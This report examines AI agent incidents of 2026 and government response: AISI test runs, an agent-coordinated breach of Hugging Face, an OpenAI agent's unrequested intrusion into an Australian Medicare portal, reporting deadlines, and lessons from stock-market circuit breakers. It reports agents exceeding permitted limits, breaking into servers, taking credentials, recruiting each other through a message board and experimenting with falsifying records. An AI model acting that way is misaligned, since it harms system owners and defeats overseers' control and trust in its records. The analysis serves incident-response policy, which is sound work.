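Agents misbehaved in 8 per cent of AISI's 122 runs, but this figure does not show how often a product that people use at work would do the same. AISI had turned off the developers' cyber safeguards and opened up internet access to measure the most the models could do. It had also set a hard problem, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the problem within the permitted limits. These conditions do not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents broke the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the problem within them.

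The result also depends heavily on the mix of models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the headline figure would have been 21 per cent. Even that would be a shaky estimate. Many of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent trials because some later agents followed instructions it had left.

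The 700 attackers were among 1,200 agents that had found the message board, out of tens of thousands in the tests. These 1,200 often had impossible tasks, and other agents on the board asked them to join in. The figures therefore do not show that 58 per cent of OpenAI's agents would attack a company.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into the systems around it. Giving the model the standing instructions and software that customers use could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, and even the lower rate leaves some risk when millions of people use them. But the result shows that a rate from a laboratory test can greatly overstate how often a commercial product would attempt a break-in.

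The incidents are still evidence that current agents can do these things. A government can use them to decide what to prepare for, even if it cannot use them to predict how often such incidents will happen.

### How fast agents attack

Many benchmarks measure AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. These figures describe how difficult the work is, so governments cannot use them to work out how long they have to contain an attack, which depends on how long the attack takes by the clock. An agent might finish an eight-hour task in 20 minutes, or spend two days on it.

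There are only a few measurements of how fast AI agents carry out intrusions. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* (2026) reports that on 10 May 2026 the security company Sysdig observed an AI agent go from a first break-in to stealing data from a database in under an hour. Sysdig attributed the break-in to an attacker, so this was not a control incident, but it indicates how fast an agent can move. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents at Hugging Face took 4 hours 53 minutes to get from their first foothold to full control of some machines. Both figures come second-hand from company blogs. OpenAI's figure of under 13 hours is longer because it covers the time until the agents had high-level access to several clusters.

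If officials had known about each attack from its first minute and followed COBR's day-two timetable, the thief in May would have finished while departments were still sending in their returns. Officials would have met before the agents took full control of machines at Hugging Face, but ministers would have met only afterwards, almost six hours before the 13-hour mark. Both attacks succeeded and were noticed, so they may not be typical. Nobody has published a median time that includes failed attacks.

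The agents at Hugging Face were far slower than Slammer, which infected most of its targets within ten minutes, but they could share what they learned. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. When one of them confirmed a way to get data out of Hugging Face on 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent that day. The number of attackers can therefore jump within hours even if no agent copies itself, and stopping the agent that made the discovery does little good once the others have read about it.

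## The Medicare portal breach and standing reporting channels

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files behind the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where the Australian government publishes figures on health spending. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government by email on 10 September. The gap between the breach and the email was 83 days by the Australian calendar, but most accounts say 84 because they count from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

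Each figure combines two delays. For the first 54 days, nobody knew about the breach, and for the next 29 days, OpenAI knew but the government did not. A legal deadline or a better contact list can shorten only the second delay.

### What the agent did

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics but struggled to find them, according to the company statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to Services Australia's Medicare portal.

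On the portal, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read anyone's medical records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the information had not been behind "a particularly high fence", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). He was concerned that the agent had broken in without being asked to.

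OpenAI also found activity at other Australian bodies that is harder to classify. In Victoria, agents used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system, and the company said it was unclear how much of the information should have been accessible. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. A company that reported only successful break-ins would leave out the failed attempts, even though they might be the first sign of a dangerous agent.

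### Where the 83 days went

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released to parliament in November. Together with KBIA's account of the technical briefing and public announcement, and the date on which the national cyber centre heard, they give this sequence:

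| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, around 04:00 to 05:00 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's cyber security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness, and the agency tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 88 |
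| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator have heard | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |

Detection took 54 of the 83 days, or 65 per cent. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review earlier training runs. The government will also investigate why its own systems missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

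The other 29 days passed between OpenAI's discovery and its email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company said it had spent them "validating and investigating the facts". Checking first can be reasonable, because a false report wastes the recipient's time, but OpenAI's checking did not produce an accurate report. The email told Services Australia that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, which would give the agency less reason to cancel them. OpenAI's later public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

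The delay also left a weakness open. For about a month, OpenAI knew how to run commands on a government server, but the government did not know this was possible. The original agent had finished its work long before, but a criminal could have found the same route.

OpenAI sent its email to an address where the public reports security weaknesses. Gallagher said that staff looked at the inbox only once a day and that it received hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The email therefore went unread for almost 36 hours. Staff found it on a Friday afternoon and began checking the weakness on Monday.

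Even a minister with direct access to OpenAI's chief executive did not learn of the breach from him. Marles met Sam Altman in early September, but Altman did not mention it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said Altman had not known about the breach, although others in the company had, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

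### The hearing of 6 October

Kwon apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email.

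KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon, when asked why nobody had called a minister, said staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts. That was a sensible way to reach someone who could repair the server, but OpenAI also needed to tell the government that an AI agent had broken into one of its systems, and contacting technical staff was a poor way to do that.

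OpenAI now promises to notify those affected immediately and update them regularly. It is reviewing tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs over $500,000 a day, even though OpenAI has its own AI models to read the data.

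OpenAI also monitors models in training as they run, and an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in a way it should not. Kwon said that the week before, this had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is a single case, and the company described it while under heavy political pressure.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome a legal duty to report. Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to devise its own standard while dealing with the breaches, and that elected representatives should make more of these decisions. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had found no similar intrusions into Australian government systems, and would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it did. That could still be slower than a government would like.

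### What the Australian government did

Services Australia could protect its own server without a cabinet meeting. By Monday 14 September its staff were checking the weakness and strengthening the system, and analysts continued overnight. The government later closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. As in the NHS during WannaCry, the people who could take the first useful measure worked for the organisation that had been attacked.

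The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. The delay probably made no difference to the agent, which had long since finished, but one of them might have asked sooner whether OpenAI had found similar activity at other agencies.

Albanese then set up a taskforce, led by his own department, which is reviewing whether existing procedures suit AI incidents. A separate forensic investigation is examining the breach, and the government is taking advice on whether anyone committed an offence. The government is also considering mandatory reporting and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The released messages also show concern that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

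### Reporting deadlines elsewhere

Australia left notification to the companies' discretion, but other governments have set deadlines. The rules differ on who must report, what counts as an incident and when the reporting period begins, and few clearly cover a case like this one.

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced AI models since 1 January 2026. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agent in Australia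 got around a government's controls rather than its developer's, and it hurt nobody, so SB 53 probably did not require a report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought its definitions close to California's, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred, so a company could not easily spend a month establishing the facts. It would still have to decide whether a break-in without injuries met the definition.

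The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. OpenAI has signed the accompanying voluntary code of practice, which gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Lawyers could dispute whether these duties cover an unreleased model that broke into a server outside Europe.

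NIS2, an EU directive on cyber security, puts the duty to report on the victim. Essential and important organisations, including central government bodies, must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Member states had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, though several were late. A government agency in an EU country in Services Australia's position would not have known about the breach until OpenAI's email, so its deadline would have started only then.

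The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 also requires victims to report. An organisation must report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred. This duty does not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026.

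The table applies each rule to a comparable breach, with the same dates and an equivalent victim in the rule's own jurisdiction.

| Rule | Status | Who reports, and how soon | Would it have applied? | When the clock would have started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Probably not, without injury or deception of the developer | By 12 August, when OpenAI discovered the breach |
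| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developer: 72 hours | No, and probably not after it takes effect | By 12 August, if OpenAI then had reason to believe it was a covered incident |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026; code voluntary | Developer: without undue delay, or two to 15 days under the code | Arguable, because the model was unreleased | By 12 August, when OpenAI knew its model was involved |
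| NIS2 | In force through national laws | Victim: 24 hours, then 72 hours | Possibly, if the breach was significant enough | 11 September at the earliest, when staff read the email |
| US critical-infrastructure rule | No duty until a final rule takes effect | Victim: 72 hours | No; federal agencies report under separate rules | For a covered private victim, 11 September at the earliest |

US federal law has a similar gap. The Straits Times reports that the country has no general requirement for companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade oversight, though a bill before Congress would create one. California's law requires reports, but only for the severe cases it defines.

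### What a deadline would have changed

If these deadlines had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, a 24-hour rule would have produced a report by 13 August, 55 days after the breach. A 72-hour rule would have produced one by day 57, the code's five-day limit by day 59, and California's 15-day limit by day 69. The strictest deadline would have saved 28 days and the most lenient 14. None could have reduced the total below 54 days, because detection took that long.

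Earlier notice would still have let Services Australia close the weakness in August and let officials warn other agencies to look for similar intrusions. But a reporting deadline that starts on discovery has no effect on a company that isn't looking for breaches. It can even reward a company for looking less, since a breach that nobody finds never has to be reported. OpenAI's expensive search turned up more incidents for it to apologise for, and without a duty to monitor, the most careful company may look like the worst one. A reporting law therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor agents and keep usable records.

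How quickly a report arrives also depends on what starts the clock. "Discovery" is open to interpretation when an engineer has seen suspicious commands but has not worked out what they did. New York starts the clock at a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to treat a month of checking as part of the discovery. This rule will produce more reports that turn out to be wrong, so companies need to be able to correct a first report without a penalty.

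### A 24-hour rule with government containment

Before any of these incidents, Ortega (2025) of Apollo Research, which studies the safety of advanced AI, had proposed a stricter system for the United States in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Developers would notify a government agency of an incident immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The agency would then carry out or coordinate emergency containment where necessary.

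Under the proposal, the developer of an advanced model would write a national security case before releasing it. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose serious threats such as large cyber attacks. Anything that later weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. For example, a developer that had claimed its model could not help an amateur attack the electricity grid would have to report finding someone using it to do so. Staff on call would compare an event with a written claim, which should be quicker than debating whether the event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm.

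Ortega acknowledges that developers would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible. He suggests the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as a claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would make gaps less likely, but it would also bring back some of the judgement that the written claims were meant to remove.

Each company and the agency would name contacts for incidents. They could use a telephone line staffed around the clock, or email a standard form to an address monitored day and night. The first report would briefly describe what had happened, the effects and the measures taken so far. This would have fixed the Services Australia inbox problem for very little money.

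The 24-hour limit follows existing practice in dangerous industries. US nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of certain genetically engineered organisms. Aircraft operators must report accidents immediately. These comparisons suggest that a company can send a useful report before it understands everything. They are less helpful on detection, because nuclear plant operators watch instruments on every shift and people quickly notice a missing aircraft, while an AI agent can break into a server without its developer knowing for weeks.

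The proposal, as written, also would not have required a report about the Medicare breach, because it covers models that a company has released to the public and this one was internal. Ortega notes that developers could also write national security cases for models they use internally. That extension now looks more urgent than the original scope, since OpenAI's agents and the UK AI Security Institute's agents both caused trouble during tests in the summer of 2026.

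The proposal needs more detail on containment. Ortega's examples include coordinating electricity companies to restore power, speeding up vaccine production and using emergency powers. Most of these deal with an incident's consequences. To stop an agent that is still acting, the agency would also need the power to order a shutdown and someone on duty who could use it.

### Standing channels

A reporting deadline requires a company to send a message, and a standing channel establishes who receives it, what it should contain and how both sides will use it. Companies can also use the channel for warnings that no law requires.

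CISA described one standing reporting channel in its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025. The agency wrote the playbook with industry and foreign partners after two exercises that simulated AI incidents. It lists the details a company should share about an attack on an AI system or a weakness in one, and explains how CISA will analyse and share this information. Participation is voluntary, and the playbook gives CISA no new power over companies.

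Companies are more willing to share such details if doing so does not expose them to lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them when they share technical signs of an attack, or ways to defend against it, under the law's conditions. The law lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026 and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Information shared after that date is protected only if Congress has renewed the law again. The protection covers the act of sharing, so a developer that reported a break-in by its own agent could still face a claim over the break-in.

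The practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published on 16 October 2026 fit the Medicare breach better than most of the laws do. They deal mainly with agents in training and evaluation, and they apply even if no one is hurt. According to Eurasia Review, they recommend that a company preserve evidence, notify affected parties and share appropriate information about the incident. But companies are not legally required to follow them.

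The same article proposes a short standard record that companies and governments in different countries could exchange. It would list the agent's original task and tools, what it did beyond that task, how it was detected and contained, and the effects on others. It would also separate what investigators observed from their theories about the agent's intent. Such a record could have saved time in Canberra, where the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI's technical briefing, 12 days after the email.

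Governments also need ways to reach each other, because an agent in one country can attack a server in another. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. It also announced a wider "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the China-US AI Dialogue. Either government could use the incident channel to tell the other that an attack came from a runaway agent and was not deliberate, but the other would have to decide whether to believe it.

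A communication channel between the United States and China may go unused in a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined even though a telephone line existed. For an AI incident, both governments would need to agree that technical staff may answer at once without political permission.

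### Do channels help when events move faster than governments?

A standing reporting channel would have helped in the Medicare case, but better monitoring would have saved nearly twice as much time. If OpenAI had called a duty officer as soon as it recorded the breach on 12 August, the government would have known 30 days before the Friday when staff found the email. If OpenAI had instead detected the breach immediately but taken just as long to report it, the government would have known 54 days before that Friday.

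Other cases show some of the benefits of standing reporting channels. OpenAI briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about the PHP flaws a week before their disclosure, which gave officials time to prepare. A verified contact can also help establish whose agent is responsible, which OpenAI and Hugging Face did not work out until a week after the attack had ended.

Shared terms can also speed up the response. OpenAI's email described the Medicare breach as a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia checked it as it would a tip from an outside researcher. The phrase was accurate, but a heading such as "AI agent has accessed your server" would have been harder to leave until Monday. With agreed categories, the receiving agency would also know which reports to pass to the national cyber centre straight away.

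A company cannot report what it has not noticed, and it may notice something and stay silent. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had hijacked a German wiki only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company argued the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour and said it was working with dozens of regulators. If both claims are true, OpenAI's contact with regulators had not settled what it should disclose.

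Punishment can make companies more hesitant to report incidents. Australia is considering whether OpenAI committed an offence in a case that might have stayed hidden if the company had not reported it. A government cannot promise to overlook every crime that a company confesses, but it could be more lenient with companies that report promptly and punish concealment more heavily, so that their lawyers don't have a good argument for waiting.

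A busy channel also needs people to sort the reports. With more than 100 organisations affected by OpenAI's agents alone, a duty officer could receive a stream of minor or uncertain reports. Sending each one only to a central agency would create a queue. It would be better for the company to contact the owner of the affected system directly and copy in the national cyber centre, which could look for patterns across victims.

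Even a perfect report helps little if the person who receives it has no authority to act. In the worked example, instant notification alone saved only one of the eight hours, and no call could have been quick enough to stop Slammer. A reporting channel is therefore most useful in incidents that last from several hours to a few weeks, especially if the person who answers can isolate a system or reach someone who can.

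The Medicare agent's breach seems to have taken about an hour, so a call to the Australian government within 48 hours would have come far too late to stop it. The alarm has to reach an engineer at the company who can end the test, and the government can hear about it once the agent is off. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged a team for urgent review. It now also blocks live internet access in these research environments and gives models stored copies of web pages instead.

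## Automatic trading halts

When share prices fall far enough, a circuit breaker automatically stops trading on a stock exchange almost at once, under a rule that regulators approved years earlier. Regulators accepted automatic halts because prices can collapse in less time than it takes to arrange a conference call. These halts are a good test of when an automatic rule works, because exchanges record them to the second and some of them went badly.

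### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when, at 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and selling it is a quick way to insure against a fall in the whole market. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what followed.

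The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as others traded more. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the sales at first. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) found that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last good prices before slower traders could. The E-mini fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m. buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

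At that moment the futures exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), the executive chairman of the company that owns the exchange explained how the pause worked. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. When buyers are scarce, one stop order can push the price down far enough to set off the next. On 6 May a chain of them took the E-mini from 1,062 points to 1,056 within about a second, and more were about to follow. The software was set to pause trading when stop orders moved the price by six points, or about half a per cent. During the pause traders could place, change or cancel orders, but they could not place new orders to trade at whatever price was available.

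Trading resumed at 2:45:33 p.m. at a price of 1,056.75, which rose to 1,097 within three minutes. Duffy credited the pause, which his own company had designed, with the recovery. The timing supports his view, but prices might have recovered anyway once they were low enough to attract buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues, most of whom had worked for the CFTC, also recommended short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening.

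Individual shares had no such protection. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in some of them, but orders could still go to exchanges that had not. It slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, and 104 seconds later Accenture shares sold for one cent. Duffy blamed this rerouting for continued falls in the shares of three companies, including 3M. But rerouting cannot explain 3M's lowest price, which came nearly five minutes before the NYSE slowed trading in its shares.

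Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Some paid as much as $100,000 for a single share. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, which involved 286 securities by the SEC's count.

### Thresholds that were too low, then too high

The United States already had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but the flash crash did not trigger it. Connault (2020), who works for the stock exchange IEX, traces its history in *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)*. The industry introduced it in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of leading shares lost 22.6 per cent in one day. It first halted trading on 27 October 1997, when the Dow fell 7.2 per cent. Most people thought that halt was unnecessary, and the Dow recovered more than half of the loss the next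 day, so the exchanges raised the lowest threshold to 10 per cent. The Dow fell 9.2 per cent in the flash crash, and many of the same people wished trading had stopped.

Regulators and exchanges then made two changes. For single stocks, they began in 2010 with a five-minute pause whenever a price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. This stopped trading only after people had already traded at bad prices, so from 2013 they replaced it with price bands:

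1. A computer averages the prices at which a stock has traded over the last five minutes.
2. It sets a band around that average. For most large companies, the band runs from 5 per cent below to 5 per cent above for most of the day.
3. Exchanges must not carry out trades outside the band.
4. If the price sticks at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every exchange.
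5. The main exchange then reopens trading with an auction, which matches waiting buyers and sellers at a single price.

If the average price is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. This band moves down with the average, so the price can still fall a long way, but it can't go from $40 to one cent in two minutes.

For the market as a whole, the exchanges lowered the thresholds to falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500, measured from the previous day's close. If the index closed at 5,000 on Monday, these rules would apply on Tuesday:

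| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 4,650 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13 per cent | 4,350 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20 per cent | 4,000 | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

If the index falls to 4,650 at 10:10 on Tuesday morning, trading stops until 10:25. If the index then rises to 4,700 and drops back to 4,650, trading continues, because each threshold can stop the market only once a day. The next halt comes if the index falls to 4,350. If the index closes at 4,400, Wednesday's thresholds are 4,092, 3,828 and 3,520.

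An automatic trading halt is the same whether prices are falling because of a war, a bank failure or a faulty program, so nobody has to work out why. This avoids the hardest part of delegating a decision in advance, which is diagnosing an incident before it happens. The approach works only because a very large fall is a good enough reason to pause trading, whatever the cause.

### The four halts of March 2020

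The new thresholds first stopped the market during the Covid-19 pandemic. The exchanges and their advisers set out the timings in *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021):

| Date | Index down 7 per cent | Reopening began | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | 7.6 per cent |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | 9.5 per cent |
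| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | 12 per cent |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | 5.2 per cent |

The exchanges stopped trading almost immediately once the index crossed the threshold, far faster than any committee could have decided to halt trading. Connault found that one exchange still carried out a trade in eBay shares just over 60 milliseconds after eBay's main exchange had halted.

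The index used to trigger the halt lagged behind the market on 9 March. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 was already down 7 per cent at about 9:10, before the market opened. The official index updates every second, but it uses each share's closing price from the day before until that share trades, and many NYSE shares take minutes to open. Connault calculated that an index using current prices would have halted the market at 9:30:01, over four minutes before the official one did.

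It is harder to tell whether the halts helped. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members ran the exchanges that operate the rule, and its advisers came from large trading and investment firms, so the group was partly judging its own work. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, also found that selling pressure eased and that prices became more informative after trading resumed.

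*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results. Immediately after the market reopened, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But people also traded more, and in particular bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The paper concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market. None of these studies can show what would have happened on the same day without a halt, because the rule stopped every US exchange at once.

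The market closed more than 7 per cent down on three of the four days. This does not mean the rule failed, because the halt is meant to give people time to take in the news and find a sensible price, not to undo the effects of a pandemic. Connault points out that computers do not need 15 minutes for this. He saw signs that people may have stepped in, such as large groups of orders suddenly cancelled together, but said traders were better placed to judge whether they had used the time well.

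### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A market-wide halt does not protect a company from its own software. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unwanted orders over about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

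A technician had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight order servers but missed the last one, which still had a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. When customers' orders reached that server, the program kept sending orders to the market without registering that it had already filled them. It turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold but did not own. Because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, the trades probably had little effect on the S&P 500, and no market-wide threshold would have caught them.

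From 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about an error in the order software, but these messages were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Soon after the opening, senior staff could see a huge position building up. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old program on those servers too.

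Knight's managers could disconnect the servers without anyone's permission, but the firm had no guidance on when to do so. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and the firm lost about $10 million a minute on average. OpenAI's responders faced a similar choice on 19 July 2026 and spent more than five hours investigating an alert before they began to stop the tests.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but it had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic stop at that point would have prevented nearly all of the loss, though such a tight limit might also have interrupted normal business.

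In 2010 the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to have automatic controls that block orders beyond a set limit. Knight broke that rule, even though its compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them adequate. They had mostly checked that the existing controls worked and had not asked what would happen if the order software failed. After a smaller accident in October 2011, in which Knight traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, the firm fixed that fault but did not review its controls more widely. OpenAI responded in much the same way on 5 July 2026.

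### Rushing to sell before a halt

The main objection to circuit breakers is that they can cause the panic they are meant to stop. If traders expect trading to halt when the market is down 7 per cent, those who want to sell will hurry to do so at 6 per cent, and their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. It may have played a part in October 1997. The Dow reached its first threshold at 2:36 p.m., trading stopped for half an hour, and the index then took only 24 minutes to reach the second, which closed the market early.

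China's experience was worse. From January 2016, a 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January. On 7 January its loss grew from 5 to 7 per cent within about two minutes of reopening, so the market closed after about 15 minutes of actual trading. That night the regulator suspended the rule after four trading days and acknowledged a magnet effect.

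Investors also had reasons to sell besides the rule. The yuan was falling, economic news was poor, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. Chinese shares fell by about 5 per cent again on 11 January, when the rule was no longer in force. But these worries do not easily explain why the drop from 5 to 7 per cent took only two minutes.

China's thresholds were also badly placed. With an index at 5,000, its rule would have halted trading at 4,750 and closed the market at 4,650. After the first halt, a further drop of 2.1 per cent would have left investors unable to sell. Under the US rule, the index has to fall another 6.5 per cent after the first halt to reach the second, and even then the market reopens after 15 minutes. US traders therefore have much less reason to rush to sell. The MWCB Working Group considered lowering the first US threshold to 5 per cent but decided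 against it, citing the industry's earlier experience with triggers that were too low.

Evidence from March 2020 also counts against a magnet effect in the United States. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, according to Global Trading. However, three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, which left hardly any time for a rush. The halt on 18 March is a better test because prices had been dropping for about two hours, but a single afternoon is limited evidence.

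A five-second pause gives people little reason to panic about being unable to sell, and in 2010 a pause that short seems to have been enough to break a chain of automatic orders. A longer halt makes more sense when people need time to read the news and think.

### What a workable halt needs

A trading halt works because exchanges have four things in place before prices fall: a public measure that updates continuously, an action they can easily reverse, clear legal authority and a known way to restart. In an incident involving an AI agent, some of these are in place, depending on where the agent is running.

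Anyone can check whether the S&P 500 has fallen by 7 per cent, but nobody publishes a comparable figure for the behaviour of AI agents. A developer could count blocked attempts to reach the internet or new administrator accounts on its servers. Outsiders would have to trust those counts, and some of the agents in OpenAI's tests experimented with falsifying records. The counts would also be harder to interpret, because a 7 per cent fall in share prices is serious in itself, whereas 50 blocked connections could result from an attack or a badly written task.

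Stopping an agent is easy to reverse during a test, because the developer can run the test again. It is harder to reverse when people depend on the agent. If a hospital uses one to book appointments, some patients will miss treatment while it is off. The damage an agent has already done may also be permanent. Exchanges could cancel trades after the flash crash, but when agents broke into Hugging Face and copied its private code, nobody could undo the copying.

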